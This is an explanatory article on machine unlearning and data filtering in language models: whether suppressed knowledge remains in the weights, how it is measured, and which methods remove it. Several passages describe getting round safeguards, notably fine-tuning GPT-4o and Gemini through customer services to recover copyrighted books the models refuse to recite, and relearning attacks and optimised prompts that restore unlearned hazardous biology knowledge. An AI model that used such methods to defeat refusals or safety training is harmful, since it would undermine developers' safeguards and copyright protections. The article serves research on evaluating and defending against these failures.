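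The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on supplied examples, and traced the difference to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own outputs as training data.

Khalil and Mourad (2026) report a larger loss in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*. In a competition to list every correct answer to factual questions, a base model scored 0.68 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.57. They attribute the gap to the change in weights, but part of it may come from the prompts, because they had the base model continue a text and prompted the tuned one in a chat format.

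None of these results shows that a model has lost a fact. Harmon and colleagues point out that when a model starts getting an answer wrong, it may still have the knowledge, and their questions may only have failed to elicit it. Similarly, chemists can't conclude that a soil sample is free of DDT just because a mild solvent extracts none.

### The memorised books

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used what amounts to a stronger extraction method. It tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors on three production models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three refuse to recite long passages when asked directly.

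The researchers split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length. They fine-tuned the models to turn the summaries back into the original text, training on some books and testing on others. For 30 of the test books, they trained the models on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, which were by 32 authors, they trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami. The models then wrote 100 versions of every test excerpt from its summary.

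To score the results, Liu and colleagues looked for runs of at least five consecutive words that matched the book, and left out phrases that already appeared in the summary. Their measure is

coverage = words of the book inside at least one matching run / all words in the book

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 percent, and its longest match was 26 words. That score is not a sign of memorisation, because the fine-tuned models' writing averaged 11.1 percent against unrelated books through chance matches alone.

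After fine-tuning, coverage averaged 35 percent for the books with same-author training and 49 percent for those with Murakami training. Some books had lower coverage, such as *Portnoy's Complaint*, at 20 percent with GPT-4o. The table shows the books with the most coverage from long runs.

| Book | Model | GPT-4o before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, counting only runs of more than 50 words |
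|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 7.9% | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 9.8% | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 9.9% | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 8.5% | 68.1% | 24.1% |

The paper's headline finding is that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026) considers that figure invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words before they call a text memorised, because a short phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by coincidence, especially when a model has written about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries also follow the order of the original sentences and may give away some of their wording.

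The study's breakdown supports much of this criticism. After training on Murakami, 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of more than 50. Runs of more than 50 words therefore covered about 3 percent of an average book. Cooper also objected that the paper lacked negative controls. The current version includes the comparison with unrelated books, but this control is lenient because a story with the right plot and characters will share more short phrases with the book than a story about something else.

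Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. The longest was 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, which no summary could have supplied. The models also often recited passages from elsewhere in the book that the summary didn't describe. With GPT-4o, these made up 40 percent of the matches longer than 20 words. Across more than 73,000 combinations of excerpt and model, a summary's similarity to its excerpt hardly predicted the length of the longest match. So the claim that models reproduced up to 90 percent of a book verbatim is too strong, but fine-tuning did recover long stretches of some well-known books.

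Two comparisons in the study are the most relevant to whether the text had been in the models all along. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after instruction tuning, so Liu and colleagues could test both versions on the same books.

| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

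Before instruction tuning, the model could recite up to 2,680 words in a row. Afterwards, its coverage was close to the chance level for some books. Training on Murakami's novels could not have taught the model the text of other people's books, because the novels don't contain it. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the training text was in English. This suggests that instruction tuning had suppressed the text the model recovered. But instruction tuning covers much more than safety, so the drop can't be attributed to refusal training alone. Coverage didn't return to 92 percent, and the experiment can't show whether the rest was gone or only harder to bring out.

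For the second comparison, Liu and colleagues varied the training text and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels brought back about as much of the book as training on Murakami. Training on 5,736 machine-written stories, the same number of examples as in the largest Murakami set, raised coverage only slightly and brought back almost no long passages. If the training had simply taught the models to expand summaries into prose, or if the summaries had given away the text, the machine-written stories should have brought back the book too.

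Liu and colleagues think training on Woolf's novels worked because the models had almost certainly processed them in pretraining, so training on them again restored access to other stored books. But Woolf's prose is also probably much closer to Margaret Atwood's than a machine-written story's is, and style alone might explain the difference in results. They tried this on only one test book. Training on human novels published after the models' pretraining would help separate the two explanations.

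### Do the weights contain copies?

According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies" of what they learn from. OpenAI described models as large strings of numbers. Google similarly said that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself.

These statements are true if a copy means a readable file. But a compressed file of a novel is also only a string of numbers, and people still say it contains the novel because the right software can recover the text. By that standard, the companies' statements are wrong for some books. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 445 consecutive words of *Sapiens* when given a summary. Cooper and colleagues had earlier extracted the whole first Harry Potter novel, more than 300 pages, almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller Meta model.

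For most of the tested books, the evidence is weaker. A model that produces a few dozen scattered phrases from a novel may have memorised fragments of it, or may be good at guessing. Models reproduced more of the popular books than of the obscure ones, probably because the training text contained more copies of them and quotations from them. These results therefore don't support a blanket claim that models store their training data.

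### When a change of behaviour is enough

Developers may want a model to keep knowledge that it shouldn't share. A chatbot that warns someone not to mix two cleaning products has to know that together they give off a poisonous gas. If training had removed that knowledge, the chatbot could not give the warning or recognise a request for help making the gas. A model that could not recite any copyrighted text might also be worse at noticing when a user's essay copies from a novel.

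Safety fine-tuning can also make a real and lasting change to a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Du and colleagues found that fine-tuning left the maps of stored facts almost unchanged but altered the refusal direction, so the way the model refused had changed internally. People can know how to pick locks without having any hidden tendency to break into houses. Whether the same is true of a model depends on how reliably it refuses, which is a separate question from what its weights contain.

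A safeguard of this kind relies on nobody retraining the model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through services that OpenAI and Google offered customers, so recovering the books did not require stealing the weights. A company building a writing assistant might also choose their training task, turning a plot summary into prose, for ordinary reasons.

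## Is what comes back a leftover or something learned again?

A chemist who finds DDT in a trout can be sure that somebody manufactured it, because neither lakes nor properly run tests produce DDT. When a model regains a skill after unlearning, however, the skill may have stayed in the weights, the retraining text may have taught it again, or the model may have derived it from other knowledge.

Information, unlike matter, is not conserved. Chemical reactions neither create nor destroy atoms, so carbon-14 accounting can show that some DDT is missing. People can copy a fact any number of times without using it up, and a single sentence in a retraining set may put it back into a model. A fact can also turn up where nobody put it, because it follows from other facts. Researchers therefore can't do a mass balance on knowledge and have to design experiments that rule out the other explanations.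 They can retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on other, unrelated ones, or retrain it alongside an oracle model, which never had the forgotten material.

### Testing facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. They take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If it were 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the weights afterwards would be the same in either case, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

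I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights after it. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Accuracy on carefully chosen questions gives a rough estimate of this quantity. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
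2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If knowing the year of one event doesn't help predict the year of another, the retraining can't have taught the model the test answers, so it must have undone whatever was stopping the model from giving them.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for each test. The questions covered events of the twentieth century, general academic subjects, and the hazardous topics in WMDP. The model had learned all this material in pretraining. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost the model at most 5 percent of its accuracy on other knowledge. Their measure was

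recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. The rate was above 88 percent for every method on all three sets of questions.

This figure makes the recovery look a little more complete than it was, because the questions had four options and guessing gives 25 percent. Suppose the original model scored 80 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent means the unlearned model got back to about 70 percent. It regained about 45 of the 55 points above chance, or 83 percent, which is still most of the knowledge.

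Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25 percent, retraining brought back many of the forgotten years.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge that is certainly present, much as chemists try a new extraction method on samples with known contents. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent correctly. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored remained. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent.

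The test could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because restoring some facts might not help restore the others. It is also unsuitable for skills, because relearning one half of programming makes the other half easier to learn, so researchers can't hold back a part that the retraining wouldn't improve.

### Could the test itself teach the answers?

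Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests of this kind put knowledge into the model and then count it as recovered. They trained Phi-1.5, which is older than the TOFU benchmark, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. It became significantly better at answering other TOFU questions, although it couldn't have memorized those answers. They attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the questions. For instance, the correct options might tend to be worded slightly differently from the wrong ones.

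Even a prompt can carry answers. One attack on unlearned models searches for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before any question, makes the model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The attack got a model to answer about 55 percent of nearly 1,300 four-option biology questions correctly. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55), which the string had room for. This doesn't show that the string contained the answers, but when Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test, then gave the string to the same model without that training, accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

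The test with invented birthdays is the best support for the held-out design. Deeb and Roger generated the names and birth years at random, so a model could learn little about the held-out birthdays from the others. After retraining, a model that had never learned these birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones, not far above guessing.

The one exception to the main result also involved these birthdays. When a model had learned them in fine-tuning and then unlearned them with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, though it remained high with RMU. If the original model answered nearly all of them correctly, 35 percent is about what a model that never learned them would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which test unlearning on invented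 facts added to a finished model, may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

The historical years have no comparable control, because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without them. Some of the 88 percent could come from patterns in the questions, or from inference, since a model that still retains the order of events around a treaty can narrow down the treaty's date.

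Using very little retraining text limits how much a model can be retaught. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9 percent on hazardous biology. After training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the original model. It answered roughly 400 more questions correctly, far more than five harmless examples could plausibly have taught it.

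Later work has reused the held-out design with looser controls. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains models on paragraphs about each of 18 forgotten concepts, leaves out direct answers to the test questions, and treats any recovery as evidence of suppression. That inference is too strong, because a paragraph about a subject can help a model guess an answer the paragraph doesn't state.

### Facts that returned without any reminder

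Training a model only on new, unrelated facts can rule out reteaching almost completely. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a small model the hometowns, employers and other details of two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's details came from a separate list of answers. The researchers then trained the model only on new people, whose details came from group B's list.

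The model soon lost most of its recall of group A. As training continued on the new people alone, part of that recall came back, then slowly declined again. Nothing in the new biographies was about anyone in group A, so the recovered facts must have been in the weights throughout.

To find out what had hidden them, Palit and colleagues looked at the scores that the model gives to possible answers. For each fact a, they split the change in these scores since the start of the new training into two parts:

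z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c(t) is the average change over all group A facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and v_a(t) is the change specific to one fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The new training had shifted all the model's answers towards group B's list, which hid the old facts all at once. This shift weakened once the model had learned the new people one by one. The fact-specific changes kept growing and did erode the old knowledge.

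They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, using real facts it had learned in pretraining. The facts came back when the new training was about invented people, but not when it was about real products. In both cases, removing a single direction from each change in the weights restored most of the facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The experiment shows that a model can fail to produce a fact for thousands of questions and still contain it. Because it used ordinary fine-tuning, it doesn't show how often unlearning has the same effect.

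### Measuring the head start

The oracle model makes it possible to put a number on a leftover. The measure is called savings:

savings = 1 − (relearning effort of the unlearned model / relearning effort of the oracle model)

Effort can be measured as the number of training steps or examples a model needs to reach a chosen score. The idea comes from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 how much less time it took to relearn lists of nonsense syllables than to learn them the first time.

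Suppose the unlearned lock-picking model regains its skill in 100 steps and an oracle model needs 1,000. Savings are then 1 − 100/1,000, or 90 percent. If the oracle also needs 100 steps, savings are zero, because the unlearned model has no head start. A report that a skill "came back in 100 steps" is therefore hard to interpret without the oracle's figure.

How much an image classifier recovers can be a misleading measure of how much was left over. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), classifiers retrained without one class of pictures scored 0 percent on it. One relearning procedure then raised this to an average of about 66 percent on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection. Classifiers that had unlearned a class with a method called SCRUB reached only about 24 percent. Judged by recovery alone, the retrained classifiers would seem to have more left over, even though their retraining had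 excluded the class.

Savings can also be negative, meaning that an unlearned model relearns more slowly than one trained without the data. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a class with a generator retrained without it, giving each 50 training updates to learn the class. Every unlearned generator then produced less of the class than the retrained one when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces.

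A model can't lose more than everything it learned, so negative savings must have another cause. Unlearning may have left the weights in a state from which learning is slow, which some methods do deliberately. If this slowdown cancels the head start from a large leftover, savings could be exactly zero. Positive savings are therefore better evidence that something was left over than zero savings are that everything was removed.

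A test should try several ways of relearning and use the fastest result. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Yoon and colleagues found that forgotten content could come back faster when they trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, than when they retrained the whole model.

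### Matching an oracle's outputs

Lee and colleagues used an oracle differently. They gave a model the best outputs any unlearning method could achieve, then checked whether it still had a head start in relearning what had been removed.

1. They trained a model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. Korean was the material to forget.
2. They trained an oracle model with the same design on the billion English tokens alone.
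3. They retrained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions fell to nearly zero.
4. They took a fresh model with random weights and trained it to copy the oracle in the same way, with the same success.
5. They trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and compared them by the fastest relearning at each point.

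The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the fresh model and the oracle, which learned it at about the same rate as each other.

Repeating the experiment with arithmetic gave the same result. The model kept addition and subtraction, and the material to forget was multiplication and division.

The three models had the same design and produced nearly identical outputs before the last step, when they all received the same Korean text. Reteaching would therefore have helped them all. The formerly bilingual model and the fresh one had copied the same oracle but started from different weights, so the head start must have come from something that survived in those weights. The fresh model's slowness is also the reason for using distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, as a remedy.

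### Could general structure explain the head start?

A model trained on English has already learned something about grammar and the world, and some of that may help with Korean. But the oracle learned the same English, so this advantage cancels out in the comparison.

Comparing the first model with the oracle does not cancel out any general skill the first model gained from Korean. It had processed two languages and twice as much text as the oracle, which might make it quicker to learn any further language. The arithmetic experiment partly answers this worry because Lee and colleagues trained both models for the same 1,000 steps, replacing the multiplication and division in the oracle's training with more English text. Retraining the models on Finnish, which none of them had processed, would be a further check. If the formerly bilingual model learned Finnish faster too, some of its advantage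 in relearning Korean would come from general skill.

Luo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They pretrained a model on English and French, then continued with English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but it recovered immediately if they put French back into the training at that stage. After about 100 steps, its internal representations of French began to deteriorate, and its ability to relearn French dropped significantly. A general head start from English can't easily explain the drop, because the model was still training on English. Behaviour also changed before representations did in a model trained on English and Turkish, which share much less structure than English and French.

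General structure probably contributes to fast relearning, but something specific to the forgotten material seems to matter too. The size of the effect in other cases is uncertain, because the models in the matching experiment were tiny by current standards and Korean made up half of their training text. A single novel is a minute fraction of a commercial model's training text.

### Reinventing an algorithm

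A model may also rebuild what it lost even if none of it remains. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three open-weight models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They gave the models programming problems with time limits that only an efficient algorithm could meet. The models could run code, and after each failed submission a copy of the same model commented on what went wrong.

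Each algorithm had 128 trials at each level of help. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded with no hint and with a plain-language description of the steps.

| Algorithm and purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: no hint | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: steps given | Gemma-4-12B: no hint | Gemma-4-12B: steps given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighbouring numbers) | 96.1% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
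| Dijkstra (shortest routes in a network) | 55.5% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Moore Vote (majority item in a list) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Strassen (multiplying tables of numbers) | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| Average of all 20 | 30.1% | 72.5% | 35.2% | 73.2% |

Nine of the algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models without hints. A model that succeeded when given the steps showed only that it could still follow instructions.

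Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning may have left knowledge behind, and the way it worked makes this likely. The models' success with the easier algorithms and failure with the harder ones therefore may not show which ones they could reinvent. The unlearning first trained the models on refusals, then rewarded readable replies that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The training questions were about concepts and deliberately excluded programming tasks like those used later. A model could therefore learn not to explain Kadane's algorithm and still be able to write it in code. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about Kadane's algorithm in any of the probe questions, yet solved 96.1 percent of the programming trials. It still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 28 percent of the probes.

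The failures are no easier to interpret, because a model may fail to find an algorithm that it still contains. In another experiment, the researchers left four models' weights unchanged and only stopped the models from writing the algorithms' names. Average success fell by 23.2 percentage points, apparently because the names help a model retrieve an algorithm. Unlearning also did some general damage, which may have made real reinvention harder. Gemma-4-12B's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 68.0 percent.

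Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent algorithms, since some successes may be recall. The limit isn't strict if unlearning also caused some of the failures, and a stronger model than these small ones might reinvent more. Models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated easier and none of the six rated harder, but this doesn't show whether they reinvented or recalled them, because the easier algorithms may also be more common in training text.

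The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the unlearned model recalled Kadane's algorithm or learned it again. Comparing it with an oracle model, one retrained without the algorithm, would help answer this, and the researchers suggest such retraining as future work. If the oracle found the algorithm in 96 percent of trials, leftover knowledge would not be needed to explain the unlearned model's success. If the oracle nearly always failed, recall would be the better explanation.

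### Inferring a fact from its neighbours

Facts about families are easier to rebuild than algorithms. In the earlier example of Anna, Ben and Clara, a model can work out that Anna is Clara's grandmother without any leftover of the forgotten fact. An oracle model that had learned who the parents were, but had never been told about the grandmother, could do the same, so the fact could still be available even if savings were zero.

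*Making LLMs Truly Forget* measures how common such routes are. For each of two models, the researchers chose the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most chains of supporting facts. They found 2,794 chains for Gemma-4-31B and 3,197 for Qwen3.5-27B, or about 30 per fact. Most other facts would have fewer.

The researchers scored how thoroughly unlearning had broken the chains, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all broken), and measured how many nearby facts kept the same answer. These are the results for gradient ascent.

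| What the model had to unlearn | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 facts only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% |
| Those facts and every supporting fact found | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Those facts and a selection that cuts the chains found | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% |

The score measures whether the premises survive, not whether the model would combine them, so it may overstate how often a forgotten fact would come back in practice. Removing the premises can also badly damage the model's other abilities. When Gemma unlearned every supporting fact the researchers had found, its score on a separate reasoning test dropped to zero as well.

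## Which methods come closest to real removal?

Filtering unwanted material out of the training text comes closest, although it prevents the model from learning the material and doesn't remove anything already learned. Its success depends on how good the filter is. Developers can also confine the material to one part of the model and delete that part, or train a model with new or damaged weights to copy only the wanted behaviour. Both methods have matched filtering in small experiments, but the evidence from larger models is weaker.

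### Leaving the material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. One learned from unfiltered text, and the others from text without material related to biological weapons. They used the biology part of WMDP as their target, which covers related but fairly harmless knowledge.

Their filter had two stages.

1. A language model picked out key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a program searched every training document for them. A blog summary, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, puts the list at about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training text.
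2. A small classifier could then read the remaining documents and rescue the harmless ones.

For the main stage of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had caught, 8.42 percent of the total. They used the classifier for one model's final stage of pretraining, where it reduced the share dropped from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the ones given filtered data trained on some text more than once.

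WMDP's questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So O'Brien and colleagues also had the models rate each answer without the alternatives in view. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on the forget set. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. This is still a modest obstacle, because the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions.

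Even a model that had never seen the forget set would learn biology from training on it, so training on unrelated text is a better test of removal. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the model, while filtering apparently left very little to recover.

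The filtered models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. The prompt contained the answer, so this doesn't show that the knowledge remained in the weights. But it limits how much removal improves safety, since many models can now search the web. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but retraining restored that ability. No combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

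O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the training text, expecting that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't clearly help, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents familiarised the models with biology in general, making answers easier to guess.

### Text that the filter misses

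A filter that judges whole documents will miss unwanted passages in harmless ones. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests filtering individual tokens, treating medicine as the unwanted subject and trying to preserve biology. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark medical tokens, then either replaced them with a placeholder or left them in the text but didn't train the model to predict them.

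They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much computing power an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. The largest model trained with placeholders did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

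These results depend on accurate labels. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge.

A model without medical knowledge can still learn to recognise medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse such questions, and the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. That model may only have learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers may have trouble applying different rules to different medical subjects.

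Developers have begun filtering their own training data, but the results are hard for outsiders to judge. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. On four-option questions, a score of 55 percent would fall to 45. The model therefore kept most of the measured ability, either because the filter missed some material or because the model could work out answers from permitted text.

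O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well it had worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that model documentation often still omits how much data was filtered.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Perfect labels are expensive, and cautious filters discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a precision of 44 percent for the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. The paper's alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains the model on all the data but directs the unwanted knowledge into a small set of reserved weights. It is a version of gradient routing, a family of methods that control which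 weights each piece of text can change.

| Training text | What happens during training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | The whole model processes the text, but training discards any changes to the ordinary weights | Reserved only |
| Labelled wanted | Training switches off the reserved weights, so the model learns to do without them | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Normal training | Both |

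After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Unwanted text in the third row could put knowledge into the ordinary weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights. With filtering, all of it would have leaked, because a filter doesn't remove text it fails to flag.

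The model seems to store what it learns from unlabelled Spanish text mostly in the reserved weights. Once labelled Spanish text has trained those weights to predict Spanish, they contribute most to the model's predictions on other Spanish text, so training changes them most.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They labelled the articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. For comparison, they trained two other models on filtered text. The weak filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

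To make the losses comparable, they worked out how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |
| Weak filter | about 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | about 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |

Higher figures are better in the first column and worse in the other two. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the dropped articles with extra training on the remaining ones.

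### Working out the savings

Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology until they predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. A model that had learned everything and then unlearned biology with RMU, the method that misdirects a model's activations, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models needed 92 million each.

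If the weakly filtered model stands in for the oracle, RMU's savings in relearning effort are

1 − 13/85 = 0.85, or 85 percent

The same calculation for every model, with each filtered model in turn as the oracle, gives these results.

| Model | Tokens needed | Savings against weak filter | Savings against strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 85% | 86% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0% | 8% |
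| Strict filter | 92 million | −8% | 0% |
| SGTM | 92 million | −8% | 0% |

RMU therefore left most of the head start in place, while SGTM left none that this test could detect. The 8 percent differences mean little. The models reached the target after 50, 325 and 350 steps, all multiples of 25, so the researchers may have checked progress only every 25 steps. In that case the two filters could differ by a single check, but RMU's savings would still be at least 83 percent.

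Neither filtered model is a perfect oracle. The weak filter leaves in any biology that appears in articles about medicine, which makes relearning easier. The strict filter removes chemistry that an oracle would keep, which makes relearning harder. Some of SGTM's slow relearning may also come from general damage, since it started out slightly worse at general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at about the same level of general knowledge. In that comparison, the later part of SGTM's relearning closely followed that of the weakly filtered model.

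The choice of oracle matters much more in Rathi and Radford's experiments. A model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens to learn medicine as their largest RMU model needed to relearn it, and a model with placeholders for medical tokens needed 13 times as many. The RMU model therefore needed 33 percent fewer tokens (1 − 1/1.5) by the first comparison and 92 percent fewer (1 − 1/13) by the second. The document-filtered model had probably learned much medicine from stray passages, which gave it a head start too. A filter that misses relevant passages thus makes an unlearning method look better than it is. Chemists face a similar problem when they look for a clean site to compare with a polluted one. The lakes outside New Brunswick's sprayed area, for example, also contained some DDT.

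In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text while repeatedly applying gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. At one billion weights, their model needed more than 20 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model with filtering alone. Compared with that filtered model, its savings are below 1 − 20, or −1,900 percent. Savings that far below zero suggest that the training mostly made medicine harder to learn, which could be a useful safeguard but isn't the same as removal.

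### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch off any combination of modules, so a hospital might get a version with virology while the public gets one without it. Producing five such versions by filtering would require training five models.

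GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. It did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. In that case, the filtered models were as good at the subjects meant to be removed as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training, while GRAM's were as good as one 60 percent of the way through. That is still a lot of ability, although some of it reflects general language skill that no filter should remove.

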